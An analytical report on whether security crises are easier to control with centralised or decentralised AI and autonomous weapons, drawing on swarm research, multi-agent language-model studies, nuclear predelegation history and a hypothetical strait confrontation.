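# Centralised and decentralised AI in security crises: coordination, control and escalation

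## What centralised and decentralised mean in a crisis

A security crisis is a confrontation between states in which war looks likely but has not begun, or has begun on a small scale and could still spread. Governments rely on commanders, pilots, radar crews and ships' captains to manage these crises, and software now does part of these people's work. It sorts sensor data, proposes targets, steers weapons and, in a few cases, picks the target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a drone that can reportedly go from detection to attack without an operator. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) puts the number of AI projects in development at the US Department of Defense at more than 300. Analysts disagree on whether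 a crisis is easier to control when one centre controls such systems or when many of them can act without central approval.

Command and control means the people, rules and communications through which a commander directs forces. In a centralised system, a single decider, human or machine, gathers the information and assigns the actions. In a decentralised system, many units decide for themselves using local information and shared rules. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by decision rights, meaning who has permission to decide what, and observe that most real forces combine elements of both. Mission command, the philosophy NATO has adopted, is closer to the decentralised end. The commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the means.

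The subordinate may now be an AI agent, software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools or machines without approval of each step. Delegation means giving a subordinate, human or AI, permission in advance to use force under stated conditions.

### Two states and a strait

Suppose two states, A and B, face each other across a strait that both claim. Each has 100 uncrewed vessels on the water and an air-defence network ashore, with radars, missile batteries and the data links that join them. Neither state has fired yet. Either state can organise its force in several ways, and three of them cover most cases.

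Under *central fire control*, headquarters assigns every shot. A vessel that detects a target reports it and waits for orders. Under *free fire by rule*, every vessel and battery may shoot when its sensors detect conditions set in advance, such as an armed vessel within two kilometres that has ignored a warning. Under *split authority*, the state delegates defence to vessels and batteries but reserves attack for headquarters. A battery may shoot down an incoming missile without orders, but only headquarters may order a shot at the ship that launched it. Split authority depends on telling defence from attack, which is easy for a missile in flight but much harder for a vessel approaching at speed.

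The vessels may also operate as a swarm, which coordinates internally and takes orders as a group. How the members divide tasks is separate from whether they are allowed to shoot.

### Information, authority and ownership

The word "decentralised" can refer to where information is brought together, where the authority to act is held, or how many independent parties own the systems. Systems can be decentralised in one of these senses but not in the others.

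State A could centralise its data but keep authority local. Headquarters could combine the sensor data from all its vessels into one picture and send it back to them, while still letting each vessel fire on its own authority. The American command in Korea had roughly this arrangement in the autumn of 1950, judging by the account in *Presidential Control of Force* (George, 1967). President Truman knew that China had, as he later put it, "close to a million men on the border", but his instructions of 8 October let General Douglas MacArthur, the field commander, judge whether to fight on if Chinese units appeared.

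In the opposite combination, information is local but authority is not. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets with their own sensors and complete a whole mission alone, but according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call. Because authority is a matter of permission, A can change who holds it in the strait overnight by an order, and B cannot tell from A's hardware who holds it.

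Ownership is different because no order can centralise it. However tightly A controls its own 100 vessels, it can only ask B to hold fire, so the crisis always has at least two deciders. Allies add more, since a partner navy might share A's radar picture but keep its own authority to shoot. Ownership can also be divided within one state, in a weaker sense. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 of the systems that serve American nuclear command and control (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*), although authority over nuclear operations rests with one person, the president.

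Armed forces can buy and build their machines centrally without settling who may fire them. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 an Autonomous Warfare Command that would supply robotic systems across the American forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command was then still a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for the path towards it. Two months after the announcement, Vincent (2026) reported further planning in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

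### Humans in, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can act alone, but an operator watches and can intervene. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's categories (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous) match these only roughly.

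Centralisation is different from human control. Central fire control keeps a human in the loop only if a person at headquarters, rather than a program, makes the decision. Under free fire by rule, a human is on the loop if someone supervises the vessels over a working link, and out of the loop otherwise. That supervision is only nominal if one person has 100 vessels to watch and two seconds to object.

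The boundaries are also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, once an operator has chosen it. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. In the strait, a headquarters could approve an attack on a flotilla, and its vessels could end up choosing among dispersed ships. Authority would then have moved from the headquarters to the vessels without anyone deciding to delegate it.

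American policy does not settle how much human involvement is enough. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no agreed definition. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a fast revision could curtail commanders' judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill that month would instead write the standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

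### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. These lines are a matter of perception, which causes much of the difficulty. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

Escalation is deliberate when one side knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of these missiles as a major escalation. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act that no responsible authority intended. German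 bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, which the other side can avoid only if it knows which actions would cross a threshold. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and sound rules of engagement. These remedies can conflict, since measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely. Weapons with autonomous functions can fail in many ways. The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

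One kind of shot fits these categories poorly. Suppose one of A's vessels sinks one of B's after applying its rules exactly, in circumstances the drafters did not foresee. Nothing malfunctioned, and nobody at headquarters chose the shot. *Dangerous Thresholds* counts badly set rules of engagement, and subordinates who do not know their leaders' intent, among the sources of accidental escalation, so the shot belongs with the accidents. As headquarters delegates more authority, more of the shots in a crisis will be of this kind.

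Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war seems likely. The idea originated in thinking about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a situation as stable when two sides that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt, even in mid-crisis, and says the idea can apply more widely. Hermann records that Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, called in 1987 for agreements on both conventional and nuclear forces to increase crisis stability. The strait can therefore be more or less stable in this sense, even though nobody there has yet mentioned nuclear weapons.

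### What managing a crisis requires

A government that wants to keep a crisis below the level of war has to know what its own forces are doing, be able to stop them, and credibly tell the adversary that it can do both. These requirements condense seven criteria that George drew from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The criteria include presidential authorisation of each military step, with the means to monitor and alter it, and pauses long enough for the opponent to read the signals. They also include avoiding any act that forces the opponent to escalate at once or looks like the start of a large war.

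President Kennedy's advisers first thought an air strike could quickly remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Planning studies showed that it would also have to hit airfields, air defences and warhead stores, and might still miss some missiles. A naval blockade was weaker and at first seemed almost irrelevant, since the missiles were already on the island. But Kennedy could divide it into steps, approve each one, and slow down or speed up between them. The blockade clearly met four of the seven criteria, while the air strike failed five.

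Korea had shown what can happen without such close control. By mid-November 1950, Truman's chief advisers all worried that MacArthur had scattered his troops too widely on the march north, but none of them raised it with the president. MacArthur began his final advance on 25 November, China attacked within days, and a long retreat followed. George stresses that MacArthur never exceeded his instructions. This is the most useful detail for thinking about machines, because a subordinate can obey every rule and still lead a government into a situation it would not have chosen. However, Washington had the information and the power to change the orders and did not do so, so the case is not a simple argument for central authority.

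AI makes the same requirements harder to meet. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reported. The sample is tiny and some of the projects were at an early stage, but knowing one's own forces requires at least monitoring them.

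In the strait, whether a vessel stops firing depends on what it does when it receives no orders. Under central fire control it needs an order to shoot, so it stops if it loses contact. Under free fire by rule it carries on without orders, so a ceasefire has to reach all 100 vessels. If A's leader promises B a halt while jamming has cut off three vessels, and one of them fires, B sees a broken promise. Split authority limits the damage because the three vessels could fire only in defence, but this depends on B agreeing on what counts as defence.

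### The opposing claims

Advocates of distribution argue that under central fire control, one strike on A's headquarters would leave 100 undamaged vessels unable to fire. A knows that B would gain a great deal by striking first, which gives A a reason to strike before B does. Military writers have long described this pressure. *Dangerous Thresholds* discusses the "use-or-lose" problem of new nuclear states whose forces might not survive an attack, and warns about valuable, poorly defended systems within an enemy's reach. Shanahan applies the same logic to submarines and mobile launchers that AI could help an adversary find. Once a state doubts that they would survive, its incentive to pre-empt rises. If authority is spread over the 100 vessels, there is no single point of failure, so B gains little by striking first and A can wait. Most of this reasoning comes from nuclear strategy, where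 the power to retaliate must survive. Extending it to cheap vessels in a strait is plausible but remains an inference.

Opponents of distribution argue that it multiplies the places where a war can start. *Dangerous Thresholds* finds that the sources of accidental escalation usually lie at the front line rather than in the centres of command, and free fire by rule makes every vessel a possible source. Suppose each vessel has one chance in 10,000 per day of firing a mistaken shot, independently of the others. With 200 vessels in the strait, the chance of at least one such shot in a 30-day crisis is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45 per cent. Under central fire control, many of those errors would instead be false reports that someone could reject. Distribution also makes the fighting harder to end, because a leader who cannot recall the vessels has nothing to offer the other side. Automated replies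 on both sides could also follow one another faster than any leader could respond, a scenario that writers on the subject call a flash war. Few wars have broken out without the authorisation of policymakers, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), so a mistaken shot is unlikely to lead to war on its own. But in nearly all of that history a person decided whether to reply to a mistaken shot, and free fire by rule on both sides would remove that decision.

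## How groups of machines coordinate

The case for distribution assumes that vessels can divide up their work without a headquarters, while the case against it assumes that a headquarters can keep track of 100 vessels. Whether either assumption holds depends on what information the machines exchange and who turns it into a plan.

### Four models of coordination

Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) sets out four models for a swarm, from the most to the least centralised. In the first, *centralised control*, every vessel sends its position, fuel state and sensor readings to one planner, human or machine, which compares the options and gives each vessel its own task. The planner can find a good plan quickly because it has all the data, but collecting it takes a lot of bandwidth. A detailed plan can also fail if the situation changes before the planner has revised it. Verbruggen's *The Question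 of Swarms Control* (2019) adds that such swarms need heavy computation, distribute commands slowly and depend on their leader.

Under *hierarchical control*, A might divide its vessels into ten squads of ten. Each vessel reports to its squad's controller, which passes a summary to headquarters. Headquarters gives each squad an area or a goal, and the squad controller picks the vessel for each task. Losing one squad controller strands ten vessels and leaves the other 90 working. But reports and orders take longer to pass through the layers, and headquarters sees only what the summaries contain.

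Under *coordination by consensus*, the vessels divide the work among themselves by voting or by auction. They only need to send each other votes or bids, so low-bandwidth links are enough. Suppose three of A's vessels detect three targets, and each vessel calculates how many minutes it would take to reach each target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
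| Vessel 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Vessel 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In each round of a simple auction, every unassigned vessel broadcasts its shortest time to an unassigned target, and the lowest bid wins. For example, vessel 1 bids 2 minutes for target 1, vessel 2 bids 3 minutes for the same target, and vessel 3 bids 5 minutes for target 3, so vessel 1 wins target 1. In the next round, vessel 2 bids 8 minutes for target 2 and vessel 3 again bids 5 minutes for target 3, so vessel 3 wins target 3. Vessel 2 then takes target 2 and arrives after 8 minutes.

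A central planner with the whole table would send vessel 2 to target 1 and vessel 1 to target 2, and every target would have a vessel within 5 minutes. The three vessels could also find this plan by adding rounds for swapping targets, but that would take longer, as Scharre expects when decentralised swarms look for the best solution. The auction also depends on every bid arriving. If vessel 2 does not receive vessel 1's first bid, it will calculate that its own bid of 3 has won. Two vessels will then head for target 1 and none for target 2.

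In *emergent coordination*, each vessel follows fixed rules about its neighbours and surroundings, as birds do in a flock, and a group pattern forms without anyone assigning tasks. The vessels can coordinate by observing one another, without messages, so jamming their radios does not stop them. Scharre compares them to the paratroopers whom Allied aircraft scattered over Normandy in 1944. The scattering wrecked the Allied plan, but the Germans found the small groups almost impossible to counter. However, the commander has no plan to inspect beforehand and may be unable to predict what the group will do.

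The Russian V2U drone relies partly on this kind of observation, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the order of attack. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over the first drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind it follow.

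### What the links allow

If 100 vessels each report to one hub, they need 100 links. If every vessel talks to every other, they need 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950. If each talks only to its six nearest neighbours, they need about 100 × 6 ÷ 2 = 300, or slightly fewer, because vessels at the edge have fewer neighbours. Doubling the fleet doubles the number of hub links and neighbour links but roughly quadruples the number of all-to-all links, to 19,900.

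How the vessels are linked affects how quickly a warning spreads. With a hub, a warning from one vessel reaches all the others in two steps, provided the hub can process 100 vessels' reports without a queue. All-to-all links need only one step, but 100 transmitters then compete for the same radio frequencies. With neighbour links, the warning passes from vessel to vessel. If the fleet sails in ten staggered rows of ten, it needs about 14 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner.

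A hub is also easier to jam. B can cut all 100 links at once by jamming the hub's receiver. To split the staggered fleet between two rows, B would have to cut 19 links, and each half could still coordinate internally. However, the two halves might unknowingly send vessels after the same target. Whether headquarters could still recall them is a separate question.

The hub's advantage is that it receives all the reports in one place, which gives the operator an overall picture. Vessels that communicate only with their neighbours don't produce that picture. An operator who wants it has to collect reports from all 100 vessels, which brings back much of the traffic that the design avoids.

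Scharre's ideal is a swarm that switches between coordination models, planning centrally when it has the bandwidth and deciding locally when it does not. Engineers are still some way from building this at scale. Some Ukrainian analysts cited in The Straits Times expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because mesh networks, in which drones relay data for one another, are hard to expand.

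### Why the largest swarms have a centre

In *Drone swarms*, Vásárhelyi (2026) compares central and decentralised control after building both. His team at Eötvös University in Hungary flew 50 to 100 quadcopters in bird-like flocks with no central controller, and simulated up to 5,000. In 2015 the team founded a company to put such swarms to use. The company found few customers for large decentralised swarms and moved into drone shows, where a ground station fixes every drone's path. The world's largest swarms now fly in these shows, with several thousand drones at a time.

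He attributes the success of central control to practical advantages. When one planner defines every path, a mission runs the same way each time, which makes it easier to test and certify. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the cause. The drones can be simple and cheap because they do not communicate with one another or make complex decisions. A decentralised drone has to recover from its own faults, with no pilot to notice, for example, a wrong altitude. Drones in decentralised swarms often broadcast messages without getting acknowledgements, so each drone has to infer whether its neighbours received them.

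Vásárhelyi also disputes two common arguments for decentralisation. Advocates say decentralised swarms are easy to enlarge, but in his experience the interactions between drones become chaotic and hard to predict as numbers grow. Advocates also say such swarms survive failures better, but he replies that engineers can build redundancy into a central system too, though it keeps a single point of failure. He prefers a hybrid in which a central planner makes the decisions except where letting drones decide for themselves clearly helps, as in last-minute collision avoidance.

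Drone shows are weak evidence about war. The choreographer knows every path before take-off, the drones stay within reach of the ground station, and nobody jams them or shoots at them. These conditions remove the main military reason for decentralising. Vásárhelyi also runs a company that develops software for central control. He acknowledges that the weak demand is partly due to customers' habits, since drone users expect to be in charge of the machine. His point about tracing faults applies better to war, because a navy that has to explain a mistaken shot to an adversary within hours would need to know which machine decided what.

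### What fielded swarms do

Many reports from Ukraine use "swarm" for any large group of drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) proposes reserving the term for drones that share information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses. Verbruggen similarly uses "proto-swarm" for an attack by many machines that don't coordinate with each other. Most Russian raids with Shahed drones don't meet the stricter definition, because the hundreds of drones fly assigned routes. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 1 June 2025, in which 117 small drones struck air bases deep inside Russia, doesn't meet it either, because the attack was coordinated in advance, during 18 months of preparation. The raid still did strategic damage, so numbers and planning can matter a great deal without swarming.

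TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* relayed an article from the Russian defence ministry's magazine in July 2026. The article claimed that groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, divided reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles among themselves, and it put the overload on Ukrainian air defences at 300 to 400 per cent. This account is unverified, and 20 to 30 drones arriving together could overload a defence without communicating with each other. A month later, Militarnyi saw no public evidence that Shaheds redistribute missions in large raids.

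The best-documented case of real coordination is the software of Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. An operator defines the mission and the area, and the drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles, set the order of attack and adjust if one runs low on battery, according to company statements reported in Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. The groups are small. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* cites a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times in a year. Most missions involved three drones, some as many as eight, and tests had reached 25.

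Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, give a much larger figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Alex Fink is Swarmer's chief executive, and the figure covers missions that the software "supported", without separating groups from single drones. They write that the software uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to work out which is best placed to continue, and that the operator confirms the target. In May, blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) reported Fink as saying that his company does not yet trust the technology to judge whether a target is relevant. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre described drone swarms as still in the test phase.

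Other systems in use are closer to Scharre's central planner. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that calculates routes for a whole group from an area the operator marks on a map. One battalion uses it to carry cargo and doubled its deliveries within a month. The Straits Times reports that Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, sends attack drones to orbit over an area until an operator orders a strike. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video from its Swarm Forge programme that showed several drones hitting targets in quick succession. The operator selected a target, and software called Nemyx carried out the remaining steps. Auterion, which makes Nemyx, says another drone takes over automatically if one is lost.

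In most of these systems, software controls movement and divides tasks among the machines, while people choose the targets. Groups that coordinate among themselves in combat rarely exceed eight drones. Nobody has publicly shown how 100 armed vessels would behave if each could fire according to programmed rules.

### Comparisons of software agents

Arrangements are easier to compare under controlled conditions when the agents are AI systems that run on language models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets throughout. It covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft.

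The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. *Independent* agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without checking them. *Decentralised* agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. *Centralised* agents worked for an orchestrator, another agent that divided the task and checked the results. *Hybrid* agents worked for an orchestrator and also exchanged messages with each other.

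| Arrangement | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column, the paper's best-known result, estimates from the logs of each run how much extra work failures of coordination cause. The figure of 17 for independent groups does not mean that they made 17 times as many final mistakes as a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the average success rates in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent groups and almost exactly 1 for the others. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other features of the group.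 The figures support the idea that checking, whether by an orchestrator or through debate, stops mistakes from spreading, but they are weak evidence that central control produces better results than debate.

The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, centralised groups did 81 per cent better than a single agent and decentralised groups did 75 per cent better, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately and then combine the results. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Groups also helped less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

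Hybrid groups had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for decentralised groups and 1.8 per cent for centralised ones. This does not refute Vásárhelyi's preference for a hybrid, because he would give the centre and the drones different decisions, whereas the agents in these hybrid groups discussed among themselves the same work that an orchestrator was managing.

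In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning problems to five agents running on one language model, under fifteen settings from fully centralised to fully decentralised. At intermediate settings, a coordinator split each problem into parts and randomly sent each part, with a fixed probability, to a centralised or a decentralised procedure. An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six cases. In the sixth, full decentralisation scored 95 per cent and full centralisation scored 22 per cent.

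The gains may come from splitting the problem first rather than from mixing centralised and decentralised procedures. In one of the five cases the best setting sent every part to the decentralised procedure, and in another it sent nearly every part to the centralised one. In both cases the coordinator had first split the problem, which does not happen when the approach is purely centralised or purely decentralised. Peng and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of splitting. For A's navy, the result suggests that how a commander divides a mission could matter as much as who assigns the parts.

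Larger groups also have drawbacks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on application-development tasks each agent had to process the least text in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. Kim and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, agents had too little capacity left for reasoning once a group grew beyond three or four. These limits probably do not apply directly to vessels, because language agents coordinate in sentences, while a bid in the auction above is a single number.

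Tests on office-type tasks can show whether a check catches a mistake before it reaches the output, much as a headquarters might reject a false report before anyone fires. They can also show which kinds of work a group can usefully divide. But these tests had no opponent to jam the agents' messages, destroy the orchestrator or respond to a wrong answer, which only lowered a score. A single agent was also a real alternative in these experiments, and often the best one, whereas A's vessels are in 100 different places whichever arrangement A chooses.

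### One operator, many machines

A human supervisor can keep track of fewer vessels than an orchestrating program can. Suppose each vessel is either patrolling, tracking, engaging or returning. Three vessels then have 4³ = 64 possible combined states, ten have about a million, and 100 have about 10⁶⁰. The supervisor has to notice the few differences between these states that matter. Checking 100 vessels once, at five seconds each, takes more than eight minutes.

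According to Verbruggen, operators often judge a swarm by its appearance, such as its shape, which is a poor guide to its performance. When a swarm works by consensus, operators cannot easily see a decision forming, so they do not know how close the swarm is to acting. Frequent updates from every unit would help, but they use bandwidth, and sending them through a leader adds delay.

Giving orders is difficult too. An operator can choose a pre-programmed behaviour from a "playbook", change a setting such as the distance between machines, steer one machine that the others respond to, or place virtual signals that attract or repel the machines. Most of these methods work through the reactions of individual machines, so the operator has to predict their combined effect. The playbook is simpler to use, but it is written before the mission and may not cover the situation that arises.

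Swarms are harder to control because they need time to rearrange themselves after a command, and a second command in the meantime can undo the first. In Verbruggen's example, a half-scattered swarm receives repeated orders to gather and scatters further. The operator sometimes does best to wait, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for time-critical decisions, which a navy in the strait would often face. A supervisor also cannot easily take over when something goes wrong, because watching an automated system for hours dulls attention and working out what has happened takes time.

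Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away, but small ones were in combat within five years. The systems now in use avoid part of the problem she described by keeping the groups small or the work sequential. Drones using the Ukrainian cargo software take off one after another, and the operator switches between them, flying each by hand for the final minutes. This probably works because the arrivals are spaced out, but B's vessels would not approach one at a time.

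Scharre suggests dividing the work among several people, so that one monitors the condition of the machines, another sets goals and another approves the use of force. Alternatively, each person could supervise part of the swarm. Ten supervisors would each watch ten of A's vessels, but when a target crossed from one group's area into another's, they would have to agree on who should deal with it while it was still moving.

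## Keeping authority at the centre or delegating it

A supervisor who cannot watch 100 vessels at once cannot approve every shot in time, so A has to decide which people or machines may fire without asking permission. Governments have faced this question longest with nuclear weapons, where a single wrongful use could be catastrophic and an inability to respond could invite attack.

### The always/never dilemma

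Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and never work otherwise. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) calls this the "always/never dilemma", because measures that serve one requirement tend to weaken the other. For example, a permissive action link keeps a warhead inert until someone enters a code, which stops a thief but also a loyal officer who has lost contact with whoever holds the code.

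A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose n people or machines each have authority to fire. Each has a probability p of using it wrongly during a crisis, and an enemy attack has a probability q of destroying or cutting off each one. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful use is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance that none can respond to an attack is q^n. The table uses illustrative values, p = 0.001 and q = 0.3, because nobody knows the real ones.

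| Holders of authority (n) | At least one wrongful use | None can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 9.5% | effectively zero |

Increasing the number of holders from one to five removes nearly all the risk that nobody can respond, and adds only 0.4 percentage points to the risk of wrongful use. Increasing it from five to 100 removes the remaining quarter of a point from the first risk and adds nine points to the second. If both failures are equally bad, the total risk is lowest with six holders. A government that thinks wrongful use is 100 times worse than a failure to respond should choose two holders, and one that thinks the reverse should choose ten. With these values, no plausible weighting would justify 100 holders.

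However, the model only covers whether anyone can respond, and a commander who survives still needs working links to the vessels. A vessel with no links and no authority of its own cannot even defend itself, which is the main argument for giving all 100 some permission to shoot. The assumption of independence also makes large numbers of machines look more reliable than they may be, because they may share the same software fault.

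### How a vulnerable centre affects both sides

Under central fire control, A has only one holder of authority, so in this model a strike on A's headquarters has a 30 per cent chance of leaving the whole fleet unable to fire. Advocates of distribution see an incentive to strike first in the strait, and Feaver sees the same incentive in nuclear crises. Before B attacks, A could delegate authority instead of striking first.

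A could also protect the centre. Feaver favours spending on anything that gives leaders more time to decide, such as missile defences and communications that let a president reach advisers under attack. But Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, note that hardening communications against every worst case would be too expensive, whereas delegating authority costs almost nothing. If A delegates to five commanders, B's chance of silencing the fleet falls to 0.24 per cent. This relieves the pressure on both sides only if B knows about the delegation.

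Delegation raises the risk of wrongful use, and the risk grows the longer the delegation lasts. Suppose the 0.1 per cent risk per holder is spread evenly over a 30-day crisis. The chance of a wrongful shot is 9.5 per cent if A delegates to all 100 vessels on the first day, but about 1 per cent if it waits until the last three days. However, A does not know which days will be the last, and if it waits too long, the strike may arrive before it has sent the order to delegate.

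The political scientist Vipin Narang treats delegation as a matter of timing. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that every nuclear state at some point cedes the ability to use its weapons, whether or not it also cedes the authority. Fellow political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that states which cede that ability early in a crisis endanger strategic stability. The two positions are compatible, but together they leave a government a narrow window. It should delegate late enough to limit mistakes and early enough to survive a strike, but it can only guess how long the crisis will last.

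### American predelegation

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an emergency left no time to consult him, an arrangement known as predelegation. Burr (2001) published the detailed instructions, which officials revised repeatedly until May 1960. The instructions covered only large attacks, such as a missile launched at the United States from a submarine or a major assault on American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor.

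Eisenhower tried to keep the number of holders small. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and told officials that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". According to the National Security Archive, he was particularly concerned that these commanders not pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. Six or seven is close to the best number in the model above, but that number depends on the values of p and q.

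The conditions were harder to get right. In most cases the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional invasion. Later instructions, code-named Furtherance, called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country had launched it. On 14 October 1968 the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told President Johnson that the arrangement "was dangerous". Johnson approved more limited instructions the next day.

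Successive presidents had approved the earlier orders, and the armed forces never had to carry them out, so no failure exposed the mistake. A's rules for its vessels could contain similar mistakes. An American general might have hesitated before attacking China for something the Soviet Union had done, but a vessel programmed to fire under certain conditions will fire when it detects them.

Predelegation also weakens the safeguards below the commander. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander who has to act after losing all contact with Washington must already have everything needed to issue a valid launch order. He could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone beneath him, so safety depends on his integrity. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing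 for an attack. The conditions Burr lists all describe attacks by the other side, so LeMay was claiming more latitude than the president's instructions gave.

The case for predelegation was stronger for air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads, and Eisenhower had approved it for them before 1957. These missiles were useful only in the short time before a bomber arrived, and they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake was less likely to provoke a Soviet reply. The same reasoning supports splitting authority in the strait. But even defensive use could threaten an ally's territory, and Eisenhower worried about the effect on American alliances.

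Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned to revoke some or all of its predelegation arrangements in 1976, but there is no public record of whether any survive. The first published references to them appeared in the early 1980s. This secrecy limits what we can learn from predelegation about crisis stability, because predelegation could discourage a Soviet first strike only to the extent that Moscow suspected it existed.

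### The submarine B-59

A government can also lose control of its weapons without delegating authority over them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet navy sent submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. On 27 October 1962 American anti-submarine forces pursued one of them, B-59, until its exhausted batteries forced it to surface. Soviet and American documents and testimonies published by the National Security Archive (2012) describe extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the submarines. The Americans did not know how dangerous the pursuit was. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) records that the US Navy forced another submarine to the surface on 31 October, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

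Events inside B-59 are less certain. The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, who was on board. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the Soviet general staff and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more cautious officer, told him that they could fire only if the hull had ruptured, and it had not. Savitsky withdrew the order and surfaced.

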